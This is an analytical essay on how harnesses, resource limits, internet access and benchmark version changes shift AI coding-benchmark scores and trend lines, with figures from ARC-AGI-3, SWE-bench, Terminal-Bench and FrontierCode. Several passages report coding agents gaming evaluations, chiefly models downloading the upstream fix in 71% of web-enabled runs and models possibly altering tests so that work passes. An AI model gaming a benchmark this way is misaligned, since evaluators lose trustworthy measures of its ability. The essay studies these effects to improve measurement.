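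The two harnesses handle the model's memory differently. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
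| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting. Effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, where every score was near the maximum. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A model that keeps its reasoning between moves doesn't have to work out the game again each time.

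OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was looking for the cause of a low score and had an interest in raising it, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra support the explanation.

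ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because the harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled.

### Time limits, hardware and access to answers

In September 2025, Terminal-Bench removed the agent that seemed to have taken first place on its leaderboard, because its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had set a 30-minute limit for every task. Most tasks allow five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the change gave the agent more time on 75 tasks, less on three and the same on two. The maintainers accepted that the company had acted in good faith, and within a day it had resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place. This second run showed that the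 extra time had not decided the ranking.

The score also depends on how timed-out runs are scored. In Arjmandi's study, 81 runs hit the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them had already produced code that passed the tests. Arjmandi counted those 22 as successes, but they would have been failures under the stricter rule in an early version of the study's design.

Memory can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different amounts of computing resources, using the same harness and tasks. It reports that the model scored 6 points higher with no limit than when each task was strictly held to its recommended resources.

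This gain came from fewer infrastructure errors and from new methods that the extra memory made possible. Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a program as soon as it exceeded its allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced these errors to 2.1% but didn't significantly raise the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. When the allowance was raised further, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. With the extra memory, the agent could now install large software packages or run demanding tests, for example.

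Tight memory limits favour models that write lean code. In one statistics task, some models start by installing the usual Python libraries and run out of memory before writing any code, while others program the mathematics from scratch and succeed. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

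An agent can also find the answers if the environment gives it access to the internet or the repository's full history. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. The coding company Cursor reports that blocking such access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Two groups using the same model and harness can therefore get scores 14 to 21 points apart if only one of them blocks access.

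The connection to the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return errors or cut answers short, especially with new models. It also notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, which can retain reasoning between steps.

### Why the results disagree

How much a model's score rises with its developer's own harness depends on which harness it replaces. In tests of GPT-5, METR found that OpenAI's Codex was no better than Triframe, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% between harnesses, and CAIS found that Codex scored 25 points higher than Terminus-2. These results are compatible because the other harnesses were very different. METR built Triframe for reasoning models and has it compare several possible actions at every step, while Terminus-2 provides only a command line.

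Training probably matters as well, because a model trained on one harness's tools may struggle with others. Liu and Han cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while versions without that training varied far less. This would help explain why OpenAI's models do so much better in Codex than in Terminus-2. But it isn't a general rule, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three that Liu and Han tested, and Opus 4.5 did about as well in Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's own report.

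The effect of the harness can even reverse depending on the kind of task. Arjmandi found that Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in its native harness on 61 repository tasks but 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks, so the two effects almost cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so confirming it requires a new experiment. The kind of task may also explain the large effect on ARC-AGI-3. A model playing those games has to remember what it has learned over many moves, but the Standard harness keeps only the model's notes. A coding agent can reread files and rerun tests, so forgetting its earlier reasoning probably matters less.

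A harness can add little to a score that is already near 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 93 to 95% of the easier issues in SWE-bench Verified, so a better harness could add at most 5 to 7 points on those issues. Weaker models have more room to improve, and Epoch AI observes that harnesses affect them most. In the GPT-5.4 family, for example, the two smaller models gained about three times as much from Codex as the full model did.

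Token budgets matter for the same reason. A harness that saves tokens or summarises well helps a lot when space is short, as in Lewis's experiment, but little when there is plenty. METR's budget of 8 million tokens was large enough that quadrupling it made no difference.

### Comparing native scores with common ones

Epoch AI recommends common harnesses for comparing models and native ones for testing the best agents. Mixing the two kinds of score is an easy mistake, because developers usually publish scores from their own setups and outside testers often use a common harness.

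When GPT-6 Astra launched, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, an apparent gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain of 55 points, but the other 37 points come from the change of harness.

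On SWE-bench Pro, which model scores higher can depend on whose results are used. CAIS lists scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 run in Terminus-2 next to the scores their developers reported.

| Scores compared | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 points |
| Both as reported by their developers | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points |
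| GPT-5.4 as reported, Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2 | 57.7% | 56.7% | GPT-5.4 by 1.0 point |
| GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 as reported | 50.5% | 53.4% | Opus 4.6 by 2.9 points |

Only the first row compares the models in the same harness, but it doesn't show which is better at programming, because that harness, Terminus-2, suits OpenAI's models badly. The second row is closer to what each company's customers might get, but the developers' setups may differ in hardware, time limits and access to the repository's history as well as in the harness. The last two rows mix the two kinds of score, so they don't show which model is better or what customers might get.

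In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran current models in one harness with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, about four points below the best score any developer had published by then. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls the shared prompt important for a fair comparison but notes that such a test doesn't measure the quality of the companies' own harnesses. The test also didn't include GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, which Willison suggests may not yet have been available to outside testers.

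## When does the harness change the trend as well as the score?

A harness that adds the same number of points to every model raises the trend line without changing its slope. Three things that happen in published coding scores do change the slope: newer models gain more or less from the harness than older ones, the evaluator switches harness partway through the series, or scores get so close to the maximum that the best models have little left to gain.

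### Equal and unequal gains

Suppose an evaluator runs the same models in two harnesses, P and Q, and model i scores gᵢ points higher in Q. For least-squares lines,

slope in Q − slope in P = Σ (tᵢ − t̄) gᵢ / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The right-hand side is the slope of a line through the gains. In the additive model of a score, the harness effect is the same for every model, so it cancels out and only the interaction between model and harness can change the slope. Wang and colleagues add the harness effect and the interaction to get the harness's share of the variation in scores. That total helps in judging a single score, but for a trend we need the interaction separately.

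With METR's five release dates, the denominator is 1.00, so the formula reduces to a weight for each model. The weights run from −0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to +0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding ten points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score alone would lower the slope by 8 points per year, while adding ten points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score alone would raise it by almost 5.

### Splitting progress between model and harness

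A hypothetical example shows how an interaction between model and harness affects measured progress. An old model and a new model each run in both an old harness and a new one.

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| New model | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Gain from new model | 20 points | 30 points | |

Switching from the old model and harness to the new ones raises the score by 35 points. How much of that gain comes from the model depends on which is upgraded first. If the model is upgraded first, it adds 20 points and the harness then adds 15. If the harness is upgraded first, it adds only 5 points and the model then adds 30.

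The two answers differ by 10 points because the new model and new harness together do 10 points better than their separate gains would predict. Averaging the two answers (the Shapley value in game theory) credits the model with 25 points and the harness with 10. But splitting the extra 10 points equally is only a convention. If the developer designed the model and harness for each other, neither would have produced those points alone.

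If the models came out a year apart, slopes of 20, 30 and 35 points per year would each correctly answer a different question. A careless comparison could give 15 if it took the old model's score from a rerun in the new harness and the new model's score from an early run in the old harness.

### Interactions in real scores

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains real data for several tables like this one. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harnesses on several benchmarks.

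| Benchmark | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 → 78.2 (+2.2) | 68.4 → 77.8 (+9.4) | 74.6 → 79.0 (+4.4) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 67.2 → 71.7 (+4.5) | 61.3 → 71.8 (+10.5) | 66.0 → 75.2 (+9.2) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.5 → 51.6 (+1.1) | 43.0 → 50.2 (+7.2) | Not reported |

Opus 4.5 scored about the same in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 6 to 8 points lower in mini-SWE-agent on all three benchmarks, so the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 looks much bigger there. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Liu and Han cite repeated runs of an unchanged agent whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. A difference between two gains involves four scores, so its standard error would be at least 3 points if each score came from one run. The gains in the two harnesses differ by 6 or 7 points, about two standard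 errors, and the pattern is the same on all three benchmarks.

A possible cause is the tool-call format a harness expects. According to the Qwen team, many models learn a single format in training and then do badly with others. In the team's test of format-following, GLM-4.7 had a higher success rate than its predecessor, GLM-4.6, in one harness (95%, up from 83%) but a lower one in another (zero, down from 24%). The test doesn't measure whether the model solves the issue, and the team was promoting a model that did well on it, but it shows how a new release can do better than its predecessor in one harness and worse in another.

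Liu and Han's results include a similar case. DeepSeek replaced its V4-Flash model with V4.1-Flash, and both attempted the 45 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified. The newer model scored about 18 points higher in OpenCode and 3 points higher in Claude Code, but 3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. With so few issues and only one or two runs per pairing of model and harness, the exact figures are unreliable. On 445 easier issues, Liu and Han tested whether the difference between each pair of harnesses was the same for four models. The difference clearly varied by model in the two comparisons involving OpenCode (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but the evidence was weaker for Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.06).

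*Position* (2026), a paper criticising coding benchmarks, also argues that the harness effect is "not just additive". It cites a study in which changing the model in a fixed harness doubled or tripled the share of issues solved. By itself, this result shows only that the models differ, because detecting an interaction between model and harness requires testing at least two models in at least two harnesses.

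A better harness can also flatten a trend. CAIS found that Codex beat the plain Terminus-2 harness by 25 points for GPT-5 but by only 4 for GPT-5.4. The measured gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points smaller in Codex than in Terminus-2. This fits a broader pattern of weaker models depending more on their harness, although the invented example above shows the opposite.

The interaction may also be small. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. Only one of six comparisons between harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was statistically significant, with a difference of 1.7 points. For models like these, the choice among the tested harnesses would hardly change the trend.

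### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

Switching to a new harness without rerunning earlier models can make the trend rise even if the new harness would raise every model's score by the same amount. Version 2.0.0 of Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified evaluation, released on 12 February 2026, changed the harness, environments and token limits. Epoch AI avoided creating such a rise by also rerunning key models.

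The upgraded harness has two editing tools, one modelled on Anthropic's file editor and the other on OpenAI's patch tool. Epoch AI chose them because other developers often adopt them and they have changed little over several generations of models. That stability helps in measuring a trend, but the tools might favour Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Each task runs in a bare Linux container with the software it needs. Besides the limit on uncached tokens, the harness limits each run to 20 million tokens reread from a cache. Epoch AI has seen only malfunctioning runs, such as endless loops, reach either limit. Limits this high are unlikely to hold back one generation of models more than another.

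Epoch AI's default chart shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. If the chart mixed versions, models tested only after the upgrade would have an advantage over models tested only before it, and that advantage would look like progress in the trend line. The drawback is that the chart omits older models that Epoch AI didn't rerun.

The changelog doesn't give any model's score both before and after the upgrade, so we can't tell from it whether the slope changed. We can use METR's five models, whose pass rates in the old harness rose by about 28 points per year, to show how much different kinds of upgrade would affect the slope.

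| Assumed effect of an upgrade | Change in average pass rate | New slope (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points for every model | +10 | 28 |
| 0.5 on the log-odds scale for every model | +11 | 27 |
| Ten points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | +4 | 36 |
| Ten points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | +2 | 20 |

An upgrade can therefore raise scores substantially and barely change the slope, or raise them only a little and change the slope by more than a quarter. The third row also shows what an evaluator would have measured after switching to a harness that adds ten points in July 2025 without rerunning the three older models.

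A harness can keep the same name but change in ways that affect models differently. One day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added newer versions of OpenAI's own tools for OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1. It expected no effect on existing scores, because the change didn't apply to models it had already tested. But if the new tools help, later OpenAI models have an advantage that earlier ones lacked.

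The SWE-bench team warns of a similar break in its leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. It says that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 reads the model's next action from its text, while version 2 has the model call a tool. The team also stopped fixing the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

Developers' own scores also span changes in the harness. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), which collects nine scores that Anthropic published for its models, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without the custom harness Anthropic had used earlier. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a short instruction to the prompt. According to R&D World, the instruction asked the model to use tools heavily, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests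 before starting on the issue. A trend line through Anthropic's scores includes the effects of these changes, which may have made it steeper or flatter.

### What happens near the ceiling

The 100% ceiling on scores flattens a trend. In the earlier example, a harness raises a 50% score to 62% but a 90% score only to 94%. If those scores belong to models released a year apart, the harness lowers the slope from 40 to 32 points per year.

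By September 2026, SWE-bench Verified was close to this limit. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the top three on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), as Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. It has stopped running the benchmark on new models. A model that solved every issue would beat the current leader by only 3 points, so a flat line there is weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

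The benchmark's faulty tests make these scores harder to interpret. OpenAI found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, including many whose tests reject correct solutions, so the practical limit should be well below 100%. A model that scores 97% must pass most of the faulty tasks. It may reproduce the human fix from its training data or happen to meet an unstated requirement, in which case part of the final rise in scores doesn't reflect better programming.

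Pass rates approach their 100% ceiling before merge rates do, so a harness upgrade could raise a strong new model's merge rate while barely changing its pass rate. Merge rates could then grow faster than pass rates, the opposite of what METR found, even if maintainers' standards stayed the same.

### METR's guess about merge rates

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used runs from Epoch AI's old harness. In a footnote, METR guesses that the harness affects test scores and maintainers' decisions about equally, but leaves the question for future research.

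Whether the guess is right depends first on what "equally" means. Suppose a better harness raises the average pass rate by 10 points, from 58% to 68%, and maintainers still accept about 58% of passing code, after correction for their inconsistency. The corrected merge rate then rises by only about 6 points. Both rates have risen by the same proportion, but the gap between them has grown by about 4 points.

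Instructions to follow a project's style and avoid unnecessary changes could also raise the share of patches that maintainers accept, without affecting test results. METR expects better prompting to help with such problems, which is somewhat at odds with its guess.

If such instructions led maintainers to accept another fifth of every model's passing submissions, the corrected merge rate would rise by about 17 points on average, and the level gap would shrink from 24 points to about 7. The merge rate's slope would also rise by about 8 points per year, because newer models have more passing submissions, and this would close most of the 9.6-point slope gap. The assumption is generous, since maintainers would have to accept about 60% of passing submissions instead of 40%, and they accepted only 68% of the human fixes. But even half the effect would cut the slope gap to between 5 and 6 points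 per year.

Prompts can also raise test pass rates more than they raise the share of code that maintainers would accept. Epoch AI tells models not to alter the tests, partly because a model might otherwise rename a method and change the tests to match. That code would fail because the grader uses the original tests, but a maintainer might have accepted it.

METR's guess is more plausible for upgrades that prevent crashes and failed tool calls than for new instructions about how to write code. Epoch AI's February changes to tools, environments and limits were mainly upgrades that prevent such failures, so it is reasonable to expect both scores to improve somewhat, but not to assume that the gap or its slope would stay the same.

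### A common harness or the best one for each model?

A common harness holds conditions equal and makes it harder for evaluators to favour a model. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test, and the SWE-bench team says it does not adjust its configuration to reach ever higher scores. Other researchers can also repeat the test more easily when everyone uses the same simple, open software.

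The same harness may not suit every model equally well. One that requires a particular tool format favours models that learned that format, and a minimal one may exaggerate progress if older models need more help. Updating the harness would solve these problems only if the evaluator also reran the older models. A trend that appears across several common harnesses is therefore better evidence about the models themselves than a trend from a single harness.

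Tests of each model in the best harness of its time show what users could achieve, but they are harder to repeat because harnesses change quickly. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day.

Reporting a model's score from whichever harness scored highest also biases the score slightly upward. If three harnesses are equally good for a model and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the three will on average be about 1.3 points too high. Testing three harnesses for new models but only one for old models would add that bias to the trend. It is fairer to choose the harness in advance, or to choose it on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

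| Question | What to compare | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| How much better is the new model? | Both models in one harness | 20 or 30 points |
| How much better is the agent people can use? | Each model in the best harness of its time | 35 points |
| How much did the old harness hold the old model back? | The old model in both harnesses | 5 points |

Users care about more than the score. Vats and Golev list the cost of each solved task, the time it takes and the supervision the agent needs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. A trend in scores alone would not show that a harness had halved the number of tokens needed to solve the same tasks.

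### Have harnesses improved more steadily than models?

One reader of the Entropic Thoughts post suggested that models improve at coding in occasional jumps, perhaps once a year, while harnesses steadily get better at directing them. If so, METR's flat stretch in 2025 could be compatible with programmers' impression that their tools kept improving. We can't test this with METR's data, because it doesn't include the harnesses programmers were using.

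The most direct test is to run successive versions of a harness with the same model. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that did this with 35 consecutive releases of one harness. Scores did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. This is evidence against steady improvement on benchmark tasks, but 35 releases would cover less than three weeks if the harness was updated twice a day. Larger changes over a year could still have raised scores.

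Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent nearly tied in Liu and Han's larger test, which is another reason to doubt that years of work on harnesses have steadily increased the number of issues solved. If they had, Claude Code, the more elaborate product, should have had a clear lead. It may still be better at things those tests don't measure, such as asking for clarification, responding to a review or working on a project for several days.

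The claim would have good support if several fixed models' scores rose steadily across harness versions released over a year or more, while scores in a fixed harness rose in jumps with successive models. The fixed models must predate the newest harnesses, because developers could otherwise have trained the models to work with them. The study would also need many tasks or repeated runs. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. At that precision, a harness that raised scores by 2 points a year would take two and a half years to show a clear gain.

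## Have merge-quality scores risen for the models of 2026?

METR's merge rates only cover models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The main evidence for later models is FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a model's code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. The best scores appear to have risen steeply in the first half of 2026 and then barely changed from June to September. The early rise is too large to be chance, but the estimate of its size relies partly on unofficial copies of Cognition's leaderboard. The period of flat scores is too short to show that progress stopped.

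### How FrontierCode grades a submission

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Some tasks combine several past pull requests, and others start from a freeform request. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer some of what the maintainer wants. But it gets the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style.

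The maintainers turned their standards into about 3,000 criteria, which the grader checks in six ways.

| Method | What the grader does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds its own tests to the repository and runs them | The code behaves correctly |
| Command | Runs a shell command, such as a build or style check | The code builds, follows the formatting rules and breaks nothing else |
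| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail | The agent's tests detect the problem |
| Adaptive classical | Has a language model adjust the tests or the application code to fit the agent's design, then runs the tests | The code behaves correctly, where many designs are valid |
| Scope | Checks which files the agent changed, and by how much | The agent changed only what it needed to |
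| Prompt | Has a language model review the changes against a written criterion | The code is well designed and readable |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the code, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. One that meets every blocker passes, and its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. FrontierCode's "pass rate" is therefore closer to METR's merge rate than to the share of submissions that pass a benchmark's tests.

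Every model attempts each task five times at each of its reasoning-effort settings. Cognition averages the five attempts and reports the setting with the highest average.

The pass rate and the score can be very close. In a post on X on 30 June, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks, so its passing submissions earned about 93% of the available weight on average. For this model at least, the score depended almost entirely on how often it cleared the blockers, and style mattered little unless a maintainer had made it a blocker.

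### A rejected change with the right output

In one task from jsonschema, a C++ project, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints a message to standard error with the prefix "warning:". The agent must then use this function for every warning in the codebase.

For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr` (standard error). The user still sees the right text, but the submission scores zero because a blocker criterion requires the whole message to go through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. If a later change made the function send warnings to a log file, for example, Opus 4.8's version would send only the first line there and leave the rest on standard error.

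A test that only compared the program's output would have missed this fault. The verdict is still harsh, because the task description doesn't mention multi-line messages and a contributor could fix the problem after one review comment. Repeated attempts don't help a model that makes the same choice every time. On a set of 100 tasks, one such blocker can lower the score by a full point, and a newer model could gain that point just by writing long messages differently.

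### Launch results

Lu and colleagues report scores on three nested sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). Opus 4.8 led on all three. On Diamond it scored 13.4%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the sets are nested, we can also estimate scores for the middle 50 tasks and the easiest 50, assuming the same effort setting was best on every set.

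| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6, the best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 13.4% | 3.8% | 10 points |
| Main | 34.3% | 16% | 18 points |
| Extended | 51.8% | 37% | 15 points |
| Middle 50 (calculated) | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Easiest 50 (calculated) | 87% | 79% | 8 points |

The gap between these two models is about three times as large on the middle tasks as on the hardest or easiest ones. The same models could therefore produce a steep or shallow trend, depending on which tasks an analyst plots.

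Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which tasks were hardest. If they used the launch models' results, those models' scores on Diamond and Main are somewhat too low, because a task was more likely to count as hard if those models happened to fail it. Later models' scores would not have this bias, so task selection could explain part of any rise since the launch.

### Three versions that don't fit together

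Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main at launch. Unofficial copies of the leaderboard for version 1.1 list the same model at 46.5%, 12 points higher. The cause of the rise is unconfirmed, though Cognition had warned in its June post that coming adjustments might slightly change the rankings.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet to look up a solution, but not to runs that used it legitimately. By itself, this rule can only lower scores, but revised criteria, a different choice of the 100 hardest tasks or better harnesses could each have raised them. An analyst who compared Opus 4.8 on version 1.0 with Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 would find 20 points of progress, whereas the copies show only 8 points within version 1.1.

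Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder test in October. Its tasks come from more repositories and include security fixes and performance improvements. On average, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores on both versions for six models.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
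| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 points |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 points |

Scores fell by 9 to 26 points, so no single correction can convert scores from one version to the other. The gap between the best and worst of the six models also grew, from under 8 points to almost 22. Version 1.1 may have been poor at separating models of this strength, or the two leading models may be better at making large changes. Either way, a difference of a few points on version 1.1 can correspond to a much larger difference on harder work.

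### The trend within version 1.1

The copies of the version 1.1 leaderboard put Claude Opus 4.6 at 26.9% on Main, Opus 4.7 at 38.5%, Opus 4.8 at 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% and Opus 5.5 at 54.6%. The Opus 5.5 score matches Cognition's own figure and the one in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a catalogue entry compiled largely from Cognition's data file. The other four scores lack that confirmation. LLM Reference also lists Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 52.1%.

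The next table shows how fast scores rose from different starting models to Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September 2026. Each rate is based on only two models.

| Starting model | Release date in 2026 | Score | Gain to Opus 5.5 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 26.9% (unofficial) | 27.7 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By 8 June | 46.5% (unofficial) | 8.1 | At most 28 |
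| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 53.5% (unofficial) | 1.1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.4% | 1.2 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 50.9% | 3.7 | 64 |

Merge-quality scores rise rapidly if the trend starts in February, but barely rise if it starts with Fable 5. Starting the trend with Fable 5.1 gives the highest rate, but that rate reflects a rise of less than four points over three weeks.

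A rough estimate of chance variation helps separate these cases. Each score on Main averages 500 attempts, five on each of 100 tasks. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the standard error from rerunning the benchmark would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. Most tasks are probably easier or harder than that for a given model, so the true standard error is somewhat smaller. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of two to three points.

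The gain of almost 28 points since Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance. The gain of 1.1 points since Fable 5 could easily be chance, but it would also fit true growth of 15 points per year. The models compared came out only 15 weeks apart, so an error of two to three points in the difference becomes an error of 7 to 10 points per year in the rate.

Whether OpenAI's scores rose or fell depends on which model tiers are compared. LLM Reference lists GPT-6 Luna at 42.4%, GPT-6 Sol at 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, at 53.3%, so models of the same generation differ by up to 11 points. The later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.2%, which is 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 Sol but 3.1 points lower than Astra.

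Comparing each model with a predecessor from the same line avoids that problem, and LLM Reference's figures allow four such comparisons.

| Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 53.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.6% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-6 Sol, 49.3% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.2% | +0.9 points |
| Grok 4.6, 48.0% | Grok 4.7, 47.6% | −0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 34.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 41.2% | +6.8 points |

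Only the Gemini Flash models improved by more than chance would readily explain. They started from the lowest score, so they may have been gaining abilities that stronger models already had.

### Lucky effort settings

Reporting each model at its best effort setting raises scores slightly, just as choosing the best of several harnesses does. With five equally good settings, the bias is about 1.2 standard errors, or roughly two points on Main. A model with only one setting doesn't get this boost; LLM Reference, for example, lists Kimi K3 without an effort setting. The bias affects the slope if newer models have more settings than older ones.

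A reader raised this objection on Hacker News. FrontierCode team member swyx replied that his internal charts showed no meaningful effect on the rankings, and joked that readers would have to trust him. He may be right about the rankings, since many gaps between models are larger than two points. But a two-point bias matters for a trend that has risen by only one point since June.

Another reader asked why the charts had no error bars. Swyx answered that each of the 50 Diamond tasks has 20 to 40 criteria, and that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs. Having many criteria per task adds limited precision, because one failed blocker sets the whole submission's score to zero. More runs would help more. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that Opus 4.8 had scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium. On a set as small as Diamond, chance could easily produce that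 reversal.

More effort didn't reliably raise scores on version 1.1 either. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol all have their best listed scores at medium effort. Models that think for longer may make larger changes than the task needs, which the scope checks penalise. Several settings may also be about equally good, with medium scoring highest by chance.

Critics in the discussion also objected that companies' effort settings are not comparable. One quoted scores of 49.9% for Opus 4.8 with 75,000 tokens and 44.7% for GPT-5.5 with 21,000. Swyx agreed that efficiency matters and pointed to the launch post's charts of score against cost.

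### One harness for each model

FrontierCode mostly runs models in their developers' own harnesses. LLM Reference lists Claude Code for Anthropic's recent models, Codex for OpenAI's, Grok Build for xAI's and Devin for SWE-2. Kimi K3 ran in mini-SWE-agent, while the Gemini Flash and GLM-5.3 models ran in a harness called chisel.

The rise in Anthropic's scores may therefore be partly due to improvements to Claude Code, which the published scores don't separate from improvements in the models.

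Running the same model in several harnesses would help separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's. Swyx reported that the team had examples of each model doing better outside its native harness, and he thinks the advantage of native harnesses is overstated. But he gave no figures, and LLM Reference lists only one harness per model. The comparison between the two Gemini Flash models is the best controlled because both ran in chisel at medium effort, though chisel may have changed between the runs.

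### Private tasks and a language model as judge

Lu and colleagues said at launch that they did not plan to publish the tasks, because they wanted to keep them out of training data, but Swyx told a reader that a public release was planned. Keeping the tasks private protects against some contamination, though the repositories are public and models may have learned from code that resembles the solutions. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are fair. Epoch AI's page on version 1.1 has the label "Not enough info".

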